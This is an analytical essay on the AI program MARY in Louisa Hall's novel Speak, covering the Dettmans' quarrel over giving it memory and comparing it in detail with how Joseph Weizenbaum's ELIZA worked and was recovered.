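# Karl Dettman's MARY in Louisa Hall's novel "Speak" and Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA

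## What is MARY, and where does it come from in the novel?

Louisa Hall's novel *Speak* (2015) is about MARY, a conversational program (a program that takes typed or spoken language and replies in kind), and the people whose words become part of it. Karl Dettman, a fictional computer scientist who escaped Nazi Germany as a child, writes the first version in the 1960s. Other characters extend it, and some decades later it runs inside dolls so lifelike that the government bans them. Hall modelled Karl on Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the conversational program ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s.

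The book has no ordinary narrator. Most of it consists of documents: a diary, letters, a prison memoir, chat transcripts. What holds them together is Eva, one of the banned dolls, which the novel calls babybots. At the start she is lying in a heap of other babybots on a truck going west from Houston, with her battery running down, and she passes the time by going through the voices in her memory. A page at the front lists five of them:

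- Stephen R. Chinn, a former Silicon Valley programmer, writes his memoirs in 2040 from a Texas prison, where he is serving a life sentence for creating the babybots.
- Gaby White, a girl who fell ill after losing her babybot, types to a computer program, and the transcripts later serve as evidence at Chinn's trial.
- The Dettmans, Karl and his wife Ruth, write letters about MARY and about their failing marriage.
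- Alan Turing, the real British mathematician and pioneer of computing, writes letters (of Hall's invention) to the mother of a school friend who died.
- Mary Bradford, a Puritan girl of thirteen, keeps a diary while she sails from England to Massachusetts with her parents, her dog Ralph and a husband she did not want.

Eva is not on the list. Hall told The Rumpus (2015) that she first ordered the voices by her own algorithm, which combined the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, with the rotating end-words of a sestina, a fixed form of poem. She then broke the pattern to bring the story to life, and at that stage added the babybot and let Ruth answer her husband. She also said that she had not planned how the five strands would connect, and for a while was not sure they ever would. The novel did not start from a blueprint of a machine, which matters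 when tracing MARY's descent.

### From the diary to the dolls

The oldest part of MARY is Mary Bradford's diary, which dates from 1663, though one reviewer puts the voyage in the sixteenth century, apparently by mistake. In a line that Will Byrnes quotes in his Goodreads review of *Speak*, Mary writes that "Book shall serve as mind's record, to last through generations." Some three hundred years later Ruth Dettman, a historian who lost her family in the Holocaust, finds the diary in a library archive and prepares an edition of it. Her husband's new program is named after the girl who wrote it.

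It is harder to establish how much the first MARY took from the diary beyond its name. Sarah Rachel Egelman, in her 2015 Bookreporter review *Speak*, writes that Ruth's edition of the diary gives Karl's program a voice and "the beginnings of a memory". Foster, in *Speak by Louisa Hall*, also describes Ruth using the diary as the basis for the machine's speech. Strong (2016), in *AI and the Rise of Babybots*, instead describes the diary as part of what the second version, MARY2, can recite. In the novel's closing pages, Eva recalls that one man "taught me to speak" and that the woman he married "filled me with stories". This fits Karl and Ruth and suggests a division of labour, but it leaves open whether Karl's original program drew any of its sentences from the diary before Ruth worked on it.

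MARY2 is the version with memory, which lets the program draw on earlier conversations or stored texts in its replies. Ruth wants it, but Karl will not build it. Strong credits the couple jointly with MARY2, while Clif Hostetler, another Goodreads reviewer, writes that Ruth took her husband's program and arranged for the memory herself. By the end of the Dettmans' part of the story, the machine can recount whole personal histories, including Mary Bradford's.

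Stephen Chinn has already made his name with a matchmaking website built on an insight into how people talk to one another. In 2019 he takes the Dettmans' machine and programs it for personality, and the result is MARY3. Strong writes that he added "empathy, error, and personality". The error was apparently deliberate, to make the program seem more human. BookPeople's *The Unspoken in Louisa Hall's Speak* (2015), a bookshop's notes for its reading group, credits Karl with the programs' language, Ruth with their memory and Chinn with their empathy. That is a fair summary as long as "empathy" isn't taken to mean that the program feels anything, which is a question Hall leaves to her characters.

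Chinn puts MARY3 into a doll to keep his daughter Ramona company. By the time she is in third grade, her classmates have babybots too. The dolls take in sensory information and learn from their owners through conversation. Foster reports that they scored 90% on a Turing test, in which a judge questions an unseen machine and an unseen person and tries to tell which is which. Strong reports that their minds deviate only 10% from human thought. Both reports are probably based on the same figure in the book, but they make very different claims, since a doll could fool nine judges in ten without anything in it resembling human thinking.

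At first, the dolls don't seem to harm children. Chinn remembers Ramona's school years as untroubled. Her classmates could not hurt her because she hardly cared about them. She learned things for her doll's sake, and ran so that the doll could feel movement. He maintains that he meant the babybots to show children "how much more human they were than a digital doll." In a passage that Michael Schaub quotes in Michigan Public's *'Speak' Asks Hard Questions About Communication And Technology* (2015), Gaby tells MARY3 that she and her friends had been parents to their dolls for as long as they could remember and "didn't need communities." Hall gave a similar explanation in Michigan Public's *If Robots 'Speak,' Will We Listen?* (2015), saying that the girls have been raising, teaching and nurturing something since they were babies themselves.

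The government then recalls the dolls. Eva gives the official reason as "excessively lifelike". Trucks take her and thousands of others to a hangar in the desert, where their batteries will run out. Chinn goes on trial. Strong lists the charges as knowingly creating mechanical life, intending to endanger the morals of children, and continuous violence against the family. Chinn recalls the phrase "unnatural hubris".

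Meanwhile, children fall ill. They stutter, then stiffen, and eventually cannot move. Gaby cannot leave her room. Reviewers disagree about whether the sickness or the ban came first, which matters because it determines whether the dolls or their confiscation hurt the children. Egelman writes that the authorities outlawed the babybots after people connected them with a strange illness, and the *Publishers Weekly* notice reproduced on Apple Books' *Speak* page also gives the ailments as the reason for the ban. Strong, Schaub and BookPeople all describe the illness spreading among children who have already lost their dolls. Hall agrees with them in her radio interview, saying that the girls start to freeze "when the dolls are taken away".

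She took the symptoms from a real outbreak in New York State, where girls began to twitch and stutter. People there first suspected a pollutant and later settled on psychological stress. (One Goodreads reviewer believes that the authorities withdrew the babybots for leaking toxins. That may be a trace of the same suspicion inside the story, but it is not the ground that Eva gives.)

Gaby is typing to the software that ran her doll, now without the doll. In a passage Byrnes quotes, the program tells her that Chinn "called me MARY3 and used me for the babybots." Other accounts describe the machine differently. Strong calls it a "replacement robot", a slightly less capable device that the authorities hand out to relieve the symptoms, while the publisher's description on Apple Books treats MARY3 and the dying doll as a single narrator. The passage Byrnes quotes doesn't show whether anyone gave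 Gaby the program as a treatment, as Strong says.

### How MARY chooses its words

Hall describes the mechanism twice, both times through the machines themselves. The first description is in the prologue, where Eva says that a babybot's main function is speech, which consists of questions and "responses selected from memory according to a formula." The memory holds many people's voices, and the program selects which of them should respond to the situation. Eva doubts that babybots understand the answers people give them, and adds that "there is little evidence of real comprehension."

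The second, more specific, comes from MARY3, when Gaby is trying to work out what she has been talking to. MARY3 tells her that since Chinn's changes it has picked its responses with his algorithm "rather than statistical analysis", which suggests that the earlier versions used some kind of word or response statistics. Its words are still "all chosen out of other people's responses", mostly those of a handful of people who have talked to it, including Ruth Dettman and Stephen Chinn.

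People's words enter the program's memory through documents or conversation. When somebody speaks to the program, the formula selects a voice and a reply that suit the moment, and the program gives that reply, all without any understanding.

Gaby concludes that she is really talking to those other people and that MARY3 is only a collection of voices. MARY3 agrees, then asks whether that isn't always the case. Elsewhere it argues that people who want to be liked also select a voice, after years of listening, and that the one difference is that "I have more voices to select from."

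This is a good line but a weak argument. A child learns to talk from other people but then produces sentences nobody has said before, which MARY3 has just told Gaby it never does. If the program is right about itself, this is a second, large difference between it and a child.

The novel gives mixed evidence on whether MARY3 describes itself correctly. Eva's last pages, which Hostetler quotes at length, work just as MARY3 describes. She strings together sentences from the other narrators, some plainly from the diary ("Hope to see Bermudas"), and adds little of her own. But in the prologue she describes wind farms on the mesas and solar panels that turn to follow the truck, in sentences that can't have come from a Puritan girl or a 1960s professor. She even wonders which of her voices has the right words for the journey. Either the formula can do more than select existing sentences, or Hall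 needed a narrator and didn't apply the mechanism strictly.

The second explanation seems likelier, because Hall leaves most of the engineering unexplained. She mentions a formula without saying what it computes, and says that Chinn's algorithm replaced statistics without saying what it looks for in a reply that statistics would miss. She also doesn't explain how a 1960s computer could hold a decent conversation using only one diary, whose author knew about ships, scripture and her dog.

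### What the diary supplies

The diary thus gives the machine a name, a manner of speaking and a first store of text. The most ambitious reading of the book concerns the store of text. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Hall, Louisa* describes the machines of *Speak* as coming to something like self-consciousness through the pull of storytelling over time, and not through "number-crunching".

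This is persuasive about what MARY contains. Apart from Karl's first program, every advance before Chinn's that the reviewers describe consists of somebody giving the machine more human testimony. Hall's Turing, writing decades before Karl, already hopes for a way of "preserving a human mind-set in a man-made machine", which is close to what Mary Bradford wanted from her book. But it is a less convincing account of how MARY works. Eva traces her own beginnings to a gate that opens and shuts, "0, 1", and she chooses by applying a formula, which somebody had to write, to the stories.

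Mary's way of speaking is a stranger one to give a machine. Byrnes notices that Eva talks like a poet, while Mary's sentences sound "oddly robotic". The diary lines that reviewers quote support this. "Shall attempt to remain in all instances of a rational mind" drops its subject, as a hurried diarist might, but its vocabulary is stiff, and it doesn't sound much like a frightened thirteen-year-old. But Foster counts Mary's voice among the two most enjoyable in the book and thinks Hall should write more historical fiction, and a Goodreads reviewer who found the novel disappointing still thought Mary's was probably its best voice.

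Hall may have made the diary's language stiff on purpose, so that the girl who writes it already sounds a little like the machine later named after her. Hall doesn't confirm this in her interviews with The Rumpus and public radio, but she told the radio interviewer that children at school used to tease her for talking like a robot. In the novel, Chinn's classmates use the same insult to keep him away from their lunch table.

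## Why does Karl refuse to give MARY a memory, and why does Ruth want one?

Karl and Ruth Dettman are arguing about MARY, a machine they both know well. It picks out words that other people have used and gives them back. Ruth wants to give it her dead sister's words, but Karl sees no good in giving it more words to pick from, least of all those of the dead.

Karl believes that MARY can speak but can't understand, and that no amount of stored text will change that. *Yapay Zekâ Ekseninde Kübra ve Konuş Adlı Eserlere Posthümanist Yaklaşım* (Fulya Çelik Özkan, 2025), a posthumanist reading (one that questions the line between people and machines), describes him as insisting that loading dead people's memories into a machine doesn't return them to the world. Memory would, however, make the program more convincing. Without it, a program sooner or later makes a revealing mistake, such as asking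 after a brother whose death you mentioned ten minutes ago. If it can look up what you said, you have more reason to believe that somebody is listening, although nobody is. Weizenbaum, on whom Karl is modeled, had a similar worry about machines that claim to understand. Karl has the further problem that his wife, Ruth, is the person most likely to believe MARY.

Karl's argument assumes that people take a fitting reply as a sign of a mind. The novel supports this in the first transcript of Gaby and MARY3, set decades after Karl. Gaby types that she feels like a balloon on a thin string, about to vanish. MARY3 answers "I know how you feel", and explains that it can only respond, and that when she isn't talking to it, it is only waiting. If Karl is right, this touching comparison is false, and the program produced it because it suited the moment. MARY3 had told Gaby at the start that it was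 a program, but she doubted even that and confided in it anyway.

The premise fits Ruth less well. She married the program's author and edited the diary it is named after, so she is less likely than almost anyone else in the book to be mistaken about what MARY is. If she talks to it anyway, she may want something from it that doesn't depend on its understanding her.

### The sister's diary

Hall described what Ruth wants in her interview with Michigan Public. One character, who lost her sister in the Holocaust, is driven to bring the program to life because she feels that she could read it her sister's diary and so "give her sister another chance at being alive." Hall doesn't name the character, but Ruth fits. Çelik Özkan adds the order of events: Ruth first transferred Mary Bradford's diary to the program, and then wanted to go on to the memories of her dead sibling. (This also makes it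 likelier that the Puritan diary's sentences entered the machine through Ruth, and that Karl's original had only the name.)

"Another chance at being alive" could mean that the sister herself would come back or, more modestly, that her words would be spoken again, in answer to somebody, instead of staying in a closed notebook. A historian has good reason to want the second, and Ruth had already done something like it for Mary Bradford.

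Karl's objection is very strong against the first hope. Even Eva, the doll who carries all these voices, says in the prologue that she has lived across centuries "in memory, though not in experience". A machine that holds the sister's diary has sentences about a childhood it didn't live, and holding them doesn't give the sister any new experiences.

The objection hardly works against the modest hope, because people can be glad to hear a diary from MARY without believing that it understands the diary. Karl could have complained instead that MARY removes the girl's sentences from their original order and dates, which an edition would keep. It picks whichever sentence suits the conversation and uses it to answer a question the girl never heard. That ought to bother Ruth, who edits texts for a living.

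Ruth also suspects that Karl is afraid the program might come to understand. She reasons that if he were as sure as he sounds that it can't, he would consider memory a waste of effort but have no need to fight it. This is unfair, since Karl's stated worry is about the people who use MARY, and he can hold it while being certain about the machine. But Ruth is right to notice that his refusal prevents the one experiment that could have proved him wrong.

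Reviewers describe the subject of the quarrel in three ways. Kirkus Reviews, which places Karl's side of it in 1968, says that the couple disagree over a program with human memory. The notice on Apple Books says that Ruth aims to turn MARY into "a thinking machine", and Egelman says that they disagree about how much autonomy the program should have. These are different properties, since a library has a memory but doesn't think, and a thermostat acts on its own without a memory. The novel links them because Ruth hopes that enough memory will bring the program to life, and Karl denies that any amount could. Karl and Ruth argue about each other because nobody in the 1960s chapters has a way to settle the question.

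### A quarrel about listening

Karl complains that Ruth has "chosen to converse only with MARY", while Ruth complains that he did not listen. Reviewers have tended to accept his version of events. A review carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2015) describes her as growing obsessed with MARY and ignoring her husband completely, and Totally Dublin's *Book Review* (2015) calls her "enamoured" with an AI.

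In a letter that Çelik Özkan quotes from the Turkish translation, Karl asks how long the distance between him and Ruth can last before one of them looks for comfort in somebody new. He then corrects himself, saying that Ruth has already looked for it in MARY and that he is the one who needs comforting. He begs her to come home, because otherwise he will forget why they married. This is an odd plea from a man who refuses to give MARY a memory, since he is asking Ruth to keep his past for him, the same job he won't let her give to the program.

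Ruth's complaint that Karl didn't listen to her explains much of what MARY had to offer her. A program that kept what she told it would do at least one thing that, by her account, he hadn't done. Karl would answer that being heard requires somebody who can hear, but in Ruth's experience, living with somebody hadn't been enough.

Çelik Özkan sides with Karl. On that reading, a machine that seems able to replace the couple's love drives them apart, and Karl is the one who sees the danger and keeps his distance. Karl's letters say roughly the same thing, so it matters a lot who wrote them.

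### Who wrote Karl's letters?

According to one close reader, Ruth discloses late in the novel that she entered Karl's "letters" into the machine herself. She based them on what she remembered him saying when he thought she was asleep.

Other accounts of the book don't confirm this. Egelman describes a series of emotionally raw letters between Karl and Ruth, and Çelik Özkan says both Dettmans write what they couldn't say openly. Only one reader reports the plot point, but the novel's construction makes it plausible. The voices in *Speak* are the ones in Eva's memory. Someone else must have added the private letters of a man who refused to give the program a memory, and Ruth is the obvious candidate. The list of voices at the front also has a single entry for "The Dettmans", while every other narrator has a separate one. This is weak evidence, since the two could also share an entry if they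 were simply writing to each other.

If the reader is right, Karl's case against memory comes to us through Ruth's memory, stored in the kind of machine he refused to build. The argument is still probably his in outline. Ruth had a strong motive to make her husband sound foolish, but her version of Karl argues well and accuses her of talking only to a machine and taking her comfort there. People don't often invent good evidence against themselves. The wording may be hers, though, and nobody can check the passages where he sounds selfish or self-pitying.

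Karl was also wrong to believe that his wife had stopped hearing him. She lay there taking in enough of what he said to reproduce it afterwards. But he was right that they were not having a conversation, because she passed on what she had heard to MARY and stayed silent with him.

Karl is also accused of forgetting their past. He lies awake talking about why he married, so he has evidently not forgotten it, or not yet. But if Ruth supplied recollections that he had lost, the letters are evidence of her memory and only weak evidence of his. The stored text would look the same whether he remembered these things himself or she supplied them.

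That is a serious problem for the idea that a stored text preserves a person. Karl survives in MARY in some detail, but only through what Ruth overheard and chose to enter, and nothing in the text marks what she misheard or the nights when she really was asleep. The sister's diary would be a better record, because the sister wrote it. But neither of them agreed to become part of a machine. Karl didn't know that anyone was awake, and the sister can't have been writing for a computer.

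### How Ruth got her voice

Hall had devised an algorithm for the book while wondering how a computer might write a novel. She added Ruth, who wants to bring a machine to life, late and only when she broke the algorithm's pattern. Hall described Ruth to The Rumpus as "speaking back to her husband," so in the first version Karl apparently addressed a wife who never answered. Hall compared the change to the moment when a poet breaks the meter or slants a rhyme, her favourite moment in a poem.

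It also suggests that Hall did not originally plan for Ruth to have rebuilt Karl's letters from talk in the dark. Totally Dublin found the Dettmans' letters strained and thought the form served them badly. Letters rebuilt that way might well sound strained, but Hall probably drafted Karl's before she gave Ruth a voice, so the disclosure looks like a good repair.

### Does the novel side with Ruth?

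In interviews, Hall leans towards Ruth's side. She told Michigan Public that some of her characters feel they have to stand up for a robot's right to exist. She said she finds their argument compelling because people have been terribly wrong whenever they have declared that a being "isn't fully alive". Her own rule is to assume that something is alive if it might be. She takes this rule from Alan Turing's reply to critics who said that a machine couldn't be called living until it wrote a sonnet from feelings it really felt. Hall argues that nobody can check whether another person's feelings are really felt either.

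The rule is humane and has real history behind it, since the people who murdered Ruth's sister had declared her less than human. But the terrible errors were about people, and no one was wronged when people declined to treat statues, ships and ordinary dolls as alive. The rule also doesn't give Ruth what she most wants, because MARY could be alive and still not be her sister. If MARY is alive, making it speak for a murdered girl is a strange way to treat it.

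The law in the novel uses a different standard from Karl's. MARY3 tells Gaby that the state allows it because it is classed as a "Non-Living Artificial Thinking Device", even though judges in a Turing test couldn't tell it from a human 91% of the time. The state banned the babybots because their minds came within 10% of human thought and they could also process sensation. The two figures that reviewers give are therefore separate, one for the program and one for the dolls. The officials accept that MARY3 thinks, which Karl never would, but they deny that it is alive, and Hall distrusts that denial.

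The children's symptoms are the best evidence for Karl's position. Gaby reports that forty-seven girls and two boys at her school are "freezing", though she thinks the boys are faking. She herself hasn't spoken for over a month. Whether this counts against Ruth depends on what made the girls so attached.

Amelia DeFalco's *Reading Robots* (2025) uses *Speak* as one of three case studies in how fiction represents robots, and her account would mostly clear Ruth of blame. She points out that the bodiless "chatterbots" didn't have these effects. Children bonded with the program so deeply that its removal disabled them, but only once designers had given it a body that could sense. She also argues that the ban made the damage worse. She doesn't discuss the Dettmans, but Ruth's MARY had no body, and by the reviewers' descriptions Ruth bonded with it closely enough to drop her husband. Ruth never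 froze as the children did, so DeFalco's point about the illness stands, but it is too strong as a general claim about attachment.

The transcript also suggests that the girls' attachment to their dolls, which DeFalco attributes to the body, came partly from memory. MARY3 says that it and the dolls share a stock of basic responses but differ partly in whom they have talked to. "Once you adopted your babybot, you filled her memory," it tells Gaby. The state could hand out replacements, but they wouldn't have those years in memory. Gaby's best friend began to stutter right after she got her replacement. This is weak evidence, since the replacements may have been worse in other ways and she may already have been getting ill. Still, if memory made the dolls irreplaceable, the girls were mourning the loss of what Ruth had contributed to them.

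Chinn's daughter Ramona is the more hopeful case. He calls her doll "a softly blurred mirror" that he held up to her face, and says that when she gave it up at eleven, she stepped into a world where she was a stranger. He compares this with his own boyhood friendship with another programmer, and wishes his prison sentence had been harsher. But she has grown into as caring a person as he has ever known. The doll left her a stranger among people even though she gave it up herself, so the ban can't be entirely to blame.

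Çelik Özkan concludes that those who worked on the machine before Chinn held back for ethical reasons, having accepted that people are open to emotional manipulation. This describes Karl but not Ruth. According to the same essay, Ruth had already put one diary into MARY and wanted to add another. She had her own ethical reasons for going ahead. Only Chinn goes to prison, but Strong reads the book as implying that society shares the responsibility, since technology moves at the speed society allows.

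Some readers find no verdict in the novel. Reading the End's *Speak, Louisa Hall* (2015) calls it timid because Hall raises her questions eloquently and then has little to say about them. BookPeople, by contrast, asks whether a society that tears children from companions they love can be a good one, and whether a bond is any less real because its object isn't human. The second question offers the best defence of Ruth because it doesn't depend on MARY understanding anything.

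The plot supports Karl more than Hall's remarks about robots do. He predicts that people will turn from one another to a machine that remembers them, and they do, starting with his wife. Hall shares some of his unease. She told The Rumpus that she wants her identity to be "uniquely my own", and that she hates the idea of her characters as mere parts of a larger whole, which is what they become inside MARY. Ruth's best evidence is the book itself, since without the machine's memory Eva would have no voices to go through, including Karl's. But Eva says the memories she has saved will be silent once her power runs out, so if the sister's diary is among them, the sister's second chance at life will end then too.

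## How did ELIZA work, and what did Hall change when she made MARY?

Hall's Karl takes nearly the opposite approach to memory from Joseph Weizenbaum, the man he is modeled on. Weizenbaum gave ELIZA a tiny memory, which produced the cleverest reply in the conversation that made the program famous, and by 1967 he had built a bigger one.

Weizenbaum described the program in his paper *ELIZA* (1966). A user sat at a typewriter connected to a shared computer at MIT, typed a remark, pressed the carriage return twice and waited for the typewriter to print an answer. Users could not type question marks because the system treated them as a command to delete the line. ELIZA's phrases, keywords and rules come from a separate script, and Weizenbaum had scripts in Welsh and German as well as English. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist.

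### How a sentence becomes a reply

In the published conversation, a woman complains that men are all alike and then types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." By the rules that Weizenbaum printed with the paper, ELIZA handles this sentence as follows:

1. It reads from left to right and looks up each word in the script's list of keywords. If it reaches a comma or full stop without finding one, it throws away everything so far, so "Well" goes. (Had it already found a keyword, it would have thrown away the rest of the remark instead.)
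2. It swaps pronouns as it reads. "My" becomes "your" and "me" becomes "you", which leaves "your boyfriend made you come here".
3. It picks the keyword with the highest rank, a number that the script's author assigns. Here the only keyword is "my".
4. It tries that keyword's decomposition rules, which are patterns for cutting up a sentence, until one fits. The first pattern for "my" needs a word for a relative, such as "mother", and "boyfriend" isn't on the list. The next is (0 YOUR 0), where each 0 stands for any number of words, including none. It cuts the sentence into nothing, "your", and "boyfriend made you come here".
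5. It builds the reply with a reassembly rule, here (YOUR 3), which means the word "your" followed by the third piece.

ELIZA then prints "Your boyfriend made you come here". It has turned her complaint back on her without any information about boyfriends.

Ranks matter when a remark contains several keywords. Weizenbaum's example is "I know everybody laughed at me." If the program worked from "I", it would only repeat that the speaker says she knows this. He ranked "everybody" higher because people who say it usually have somebody in mind, so the program asks who. If a keyword's patterns don't fit, the script can send the program on to the next keyword. If the remark contains no keyword, the program uses a stock phrase such as "Please go on". The largest script he had tried contained about 50 keywords.

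In the conversation, ELIZA sounds like a therapist working patiently from one parent to the other, partly because its script has four replies for "my" followed by a relative. ELIZA uses them in order so as not to repeat itself. When the woman mentions her mother, the program prints a request to hear more about her family. She types that her mother takes care of her, and it prints a question about who else in the family does. When she types "My father", it prints "Your father". Later she types that he is afraid of everybody, and it prints a question about what else comes to mind when she thinks of him.

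The woman then types "Bullies." This isn't a keyword, so ELIZA would usually respond with a stock phrase. Instead, it asks whether that has "anything to do with the fact that your boyfriend made you come here". The reply reads as if the therapist had been thinking about the boyfriend all along and had just connected him with the frightened father.

The reply comes from a rule that Weizenbaum called MEMORY. Whenever "my" is the highest-ranked keyword in a remark, ELIZA uses one of four templates, picked at random, to turn the remark into a second reply, which it saves for later. When a remark with no keyword arrives and an internal counter is in the right state, the program prints the oldest saved reply and deletes it. Going by the published keyword ranks, ELIZA had also saved replies made from four of the woman's later remarks about her parents, but it printed the one about her boyfriend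 because that was the oldest.

ELIZA already had a simple form of the memory that Karl withholds from MARY, since it kept material from earlier in a conversation and used it in a later reply. This is far less than Ruth wants. The program threw away everything else the woman typed, and it couldn't have told her whether she had a boyfriend. But a year later, in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) wrote that any continuity readers had noticed in the conversation was illusory, except in that last reply. This gives some support to Karl's fear that memory makes a program more convincing, since one saved sentence was enough to make ELIZA look thoughtful.

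### Why a therapist?

Rogerian therapy, developed by Carl Rogers, suited ELIZA because the therapist often reflects the client's words back and can ask about ordinary things without seeming ignorant. In Weizenbaum's example, a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies, "Tell me about boats." The patient assumes that he has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum stressed that the patient makes this assumption, whether or not it is true. A program in that role needs almost no facts about the world, because the person typing supplies both the facts and the reasons for the questions.

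Both ELIZA and its users had to stay in role. Users were told beforehand to imagine they had the kind of problem people take to a psychiatrist, and never to step out of the part. Weizenbaum wrote that the replies got worse remarkably quickly when users broke character.

*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) quotes a later interview in which Weizenbaum defended ELIZA's trick. He compared it to a cocktail party, where people give a fitting answer to something they haven't really understood and the conversation carries on. "It's not cheating", he said. Karl, who can't bear his wife's conversations with MARY, would probably have been less comfortable with the trick.

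### What Weizenbaum wanted next

The 1966 paper ends with plans for ELIZA that centre on memory. Weizenbaum thought the real test of understanding was whether a listener could draw valid conclusions from what it was told, and that a program couldn't do this unless it stored selected parts of the conversation. He wanted ELIZA to build a picture of the person typing. If a man said he wasn't married and later mentioned his wife, the program should infer that he was widowed, divorced or confused. Weizenbaum expected that conversations with such a program would often turn into arguments, because it would detect contradictions.

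He also wanted the new version to reveal what it had failed to understand, so that people could correct it. DOCTOR conceals this to keep the conversation going. He hoped the new program would "converse with many people and learn something from each of them". Weizenbaum wrote this as a reason for optimism, and it is a fair description of MARY3.

By 1967 Weizenbaum had replaced the original ELIZA with a program that could store results and calculate. In one demonstration, a user says that the radius of a ball is 10 and asks for its area. The program has no definition of a ball, so it asks whether to treat it as a circle and, when the user says no, as a sphere. It stores the answer, so when the user asks for the ball's diameter, it replies without further questions. Weizenbaum pointed out that the program "now has memory". He also showed it running a script by Edwin Taylor, a colleague at MIT,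 that questions a student about how to synchronise clocks in New York and San Francisco.

In the same paper, Weizenbaum made an argument about understanding that Karl would have hated. He held that nobody understands anybody completely, because that would require sharing the other person's whole life. He thought it unfair to demand complete understanding of a machine, and more sensible to ask whether it understands well enough for some purpose. By that standard, he wrote, his programs "understood what they were being told". This is easier to accept when a program is told the radius of a ball than when it is told about a woman's unhappiness, and he didn't claim that his programs understood unhappiness. But Kirkus Reviews dates Karl's quarrel with Ruth to 1968, a year after Weizenbaum published a program with memory and said that, within limits, it understood.

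### Was ELIZA meant to be a chatbot?

Shrager argues that ELIZA "was not intended as a chatbot at all". In his view, Weizenbaum built it as a platform for studying how people interpret what a machine tells them, and DOCTOR was only a demonstration. The full title of Weizenbaum's paper calls ELIZA a program "for the study of" communication between people and machines. In the paper, he proposes experiments in which researchers could let people believe that a human was typing in another room, then make the program steadily worse to see when they stopped believing it. The best evidence for Shrager's view is an unpublished outline in Weizenbaum's papers, signed by him, which begins with people who feel understood when the other party has grasped only a fragment of what they said.

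Shrager argues convincingly that Weizenbaum built ELIZA for research, but he goes too far in saying it was not intended as a chatbot "at all". Weizenbaum never ran the experiments, though a group at Massachusetts General Hospital did use ELIZA to study two-person conversation. At the end of his paper, Weizenbaum looks forward to an "interesting and even useful conversational partner". He seems to have wanted ELIZA to be both a research tool and something to talk to.

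The second use displaced the first, partly by accident. In 1966 Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote a copy in the language Lisp, and it spread through universities over the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet. In 1977, just as home computers were going on sale, a magazine printed a short version in BASIC. Shrager wrote that version, so he is partly responsible for the misunderstanding he is trying to correct. For decades most people who had used "ELIZA" had used a copy, and many believed that Weizenbaum had written the original in Lisp.

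In 2021, Shrager and the archivist Myles Crowley found a printout of ELIZA's original code in a box of Weizenbaum's papers at MIT. Weizenbaum's estate then allowed its release as open source (Shrager, 2021, *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*). Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe in *ELIZA Reanimated* how they typed in most of the roughly 2,600 lines by hand, wrote several missing functions, and loaded the result on an emulated IBM 7094, a modern program that behaves like the 1960s machine. After they corrected a single wrong character, ELIZA answered again on 21 December 2024.

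With the published DOCTOR script, the recovered version of ELIZA reproduced the famous conversation except in two places, where it lacks features that the 1966 paper describes. It did reproduce the "Bullies" reply, so the memory rule works in practice. The program crashes if a user types a number, as in "you are 999 today". The team left this bug unfixed because it was authentic.

They also found a feature that Weizenbaum had barely mentioned. If the user types a plus sign, ELIZA prints "Please instruct me" and lets the user add to or change the rules for its existing keywords. To add a new keyword, the user types an asterisk in the middle of the conversation, followed by the word and its rules. ELIZA can then save everything to disk as a new script. This explains the name. Weizenbaum called the program after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in George Bernard Shaw's play *Pygmalion* who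 takes lessons in speaking, because users could teach it to speak better. (*Reading ELIZA*, a close reading of the recovered code by members of the same team, traces the name more directly to *My Fair Lady*, the 1964 film musical based on the play.)

The teaching feature gave ELIZA a second way to keep what people told it, and this one could outlast a conversation. It is closer than the MEMORY rule to what Ruth does to MARY, because someone deliberately gives the program words to use. A patient user could have typed in much of a diary, one reply at a time.

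### What Hall changed

The biggest change is where the words come from. ELIZA mostly returns the user's own words inside phrases that Weizenbaum wrote, while MARY returns the words of other people, many of them dead. Suppose that Gaby, who feels like a balloon about to vanish, had typed "I feel like a balloon" to DOCTOR. "Like" outranks "I", but its pattern needs "am", "is", "are" or "was" earlier in the sentence, so the program would move on to "I" and print "Tell me more about such feelings". MARY3 tells Gaby that it knows how she feels. DOCTOR gives her nothing except an invitation to continue, whereas MARY3 offers her company. (DOCTOR isn't always so modest. One of its replies to "yes" is "I understand".)

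Hall's machine also selects its replies differently. MARY3 says that Chinn's algorithm replaced statistical analysis, but ELIZA uses no statistics, and a person with its script could work out its replies by hand. Hall borrowed the idea of a simple program that people confide in, but little of how ELIZA works.

Hall also took away ELIZA's memory when she made MARY. Weizenbaum had given ELIZA a little memory from the start and soon added more, which could store facts such as the radius of a ball. He apparently did so without a quarrel, because he saw memory as an engineering problem. Hall needed Ruth to want something that Karl could refuse, and it had to be worth refusing, so the memory in the novel holds a murdered sister's diary.

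Hall also changed the therapist's role. No reviewer describes Karl's MARY as imitating a therapist, and its voice comes from a girl who wrote down her own troubles instead of asking about other people's. If Strong is right that the authorities gave Gaby her program to relieve her symptoms, the role returns decades later. Unlike DOCTOR's users, who were told to pretend to be patients, Gaby is ill. Weizenbaum would have been wary of this use. He wrote in 1967 that psychotherapy was not his field, and he expected technical problems to keep conversational programs from treating real patients for a very long time.

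The two programs also have different purposes. Weizenbaum wanted memory so that a program could detect when it had misunderstood people or when they had contradicted themselves. Ruth wants it so that her sister's words will be spoken again. The ELIZA he planned might have argued with Ruth, and Karl would have had little reason to object to that.

### Karl and Weizenbaum

Hall has more or less confirmed that Karl is based on Weizenbaum. Michigan Public describes him that way, and Hall talked about Weizenbaum's own objections to machines that claim to feel when discussing Karl's moral conflict. Weizenbaum, who was Jewish, came from Berlin and fled Nazi Germany with his parents, according to *Joseph Weizenbaum* (2008), an obituary in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. Edge's *ELIZA'S WORLD* says he left in 1936, when he was thirteen, the age at which Mary Bradford sails for Massachusetts. Karl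 also escaped as a child, became a computer scientist and turned against what people were doing with his program.

Karl turns against his field earlier than Weizenbaum did, though. Weizenbaum made his full case in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), where he argued that human thought can't be reduced to logic. Hall has Karl make a similar case in the 1960s, when Weizenbaum was still extending ELIZA.

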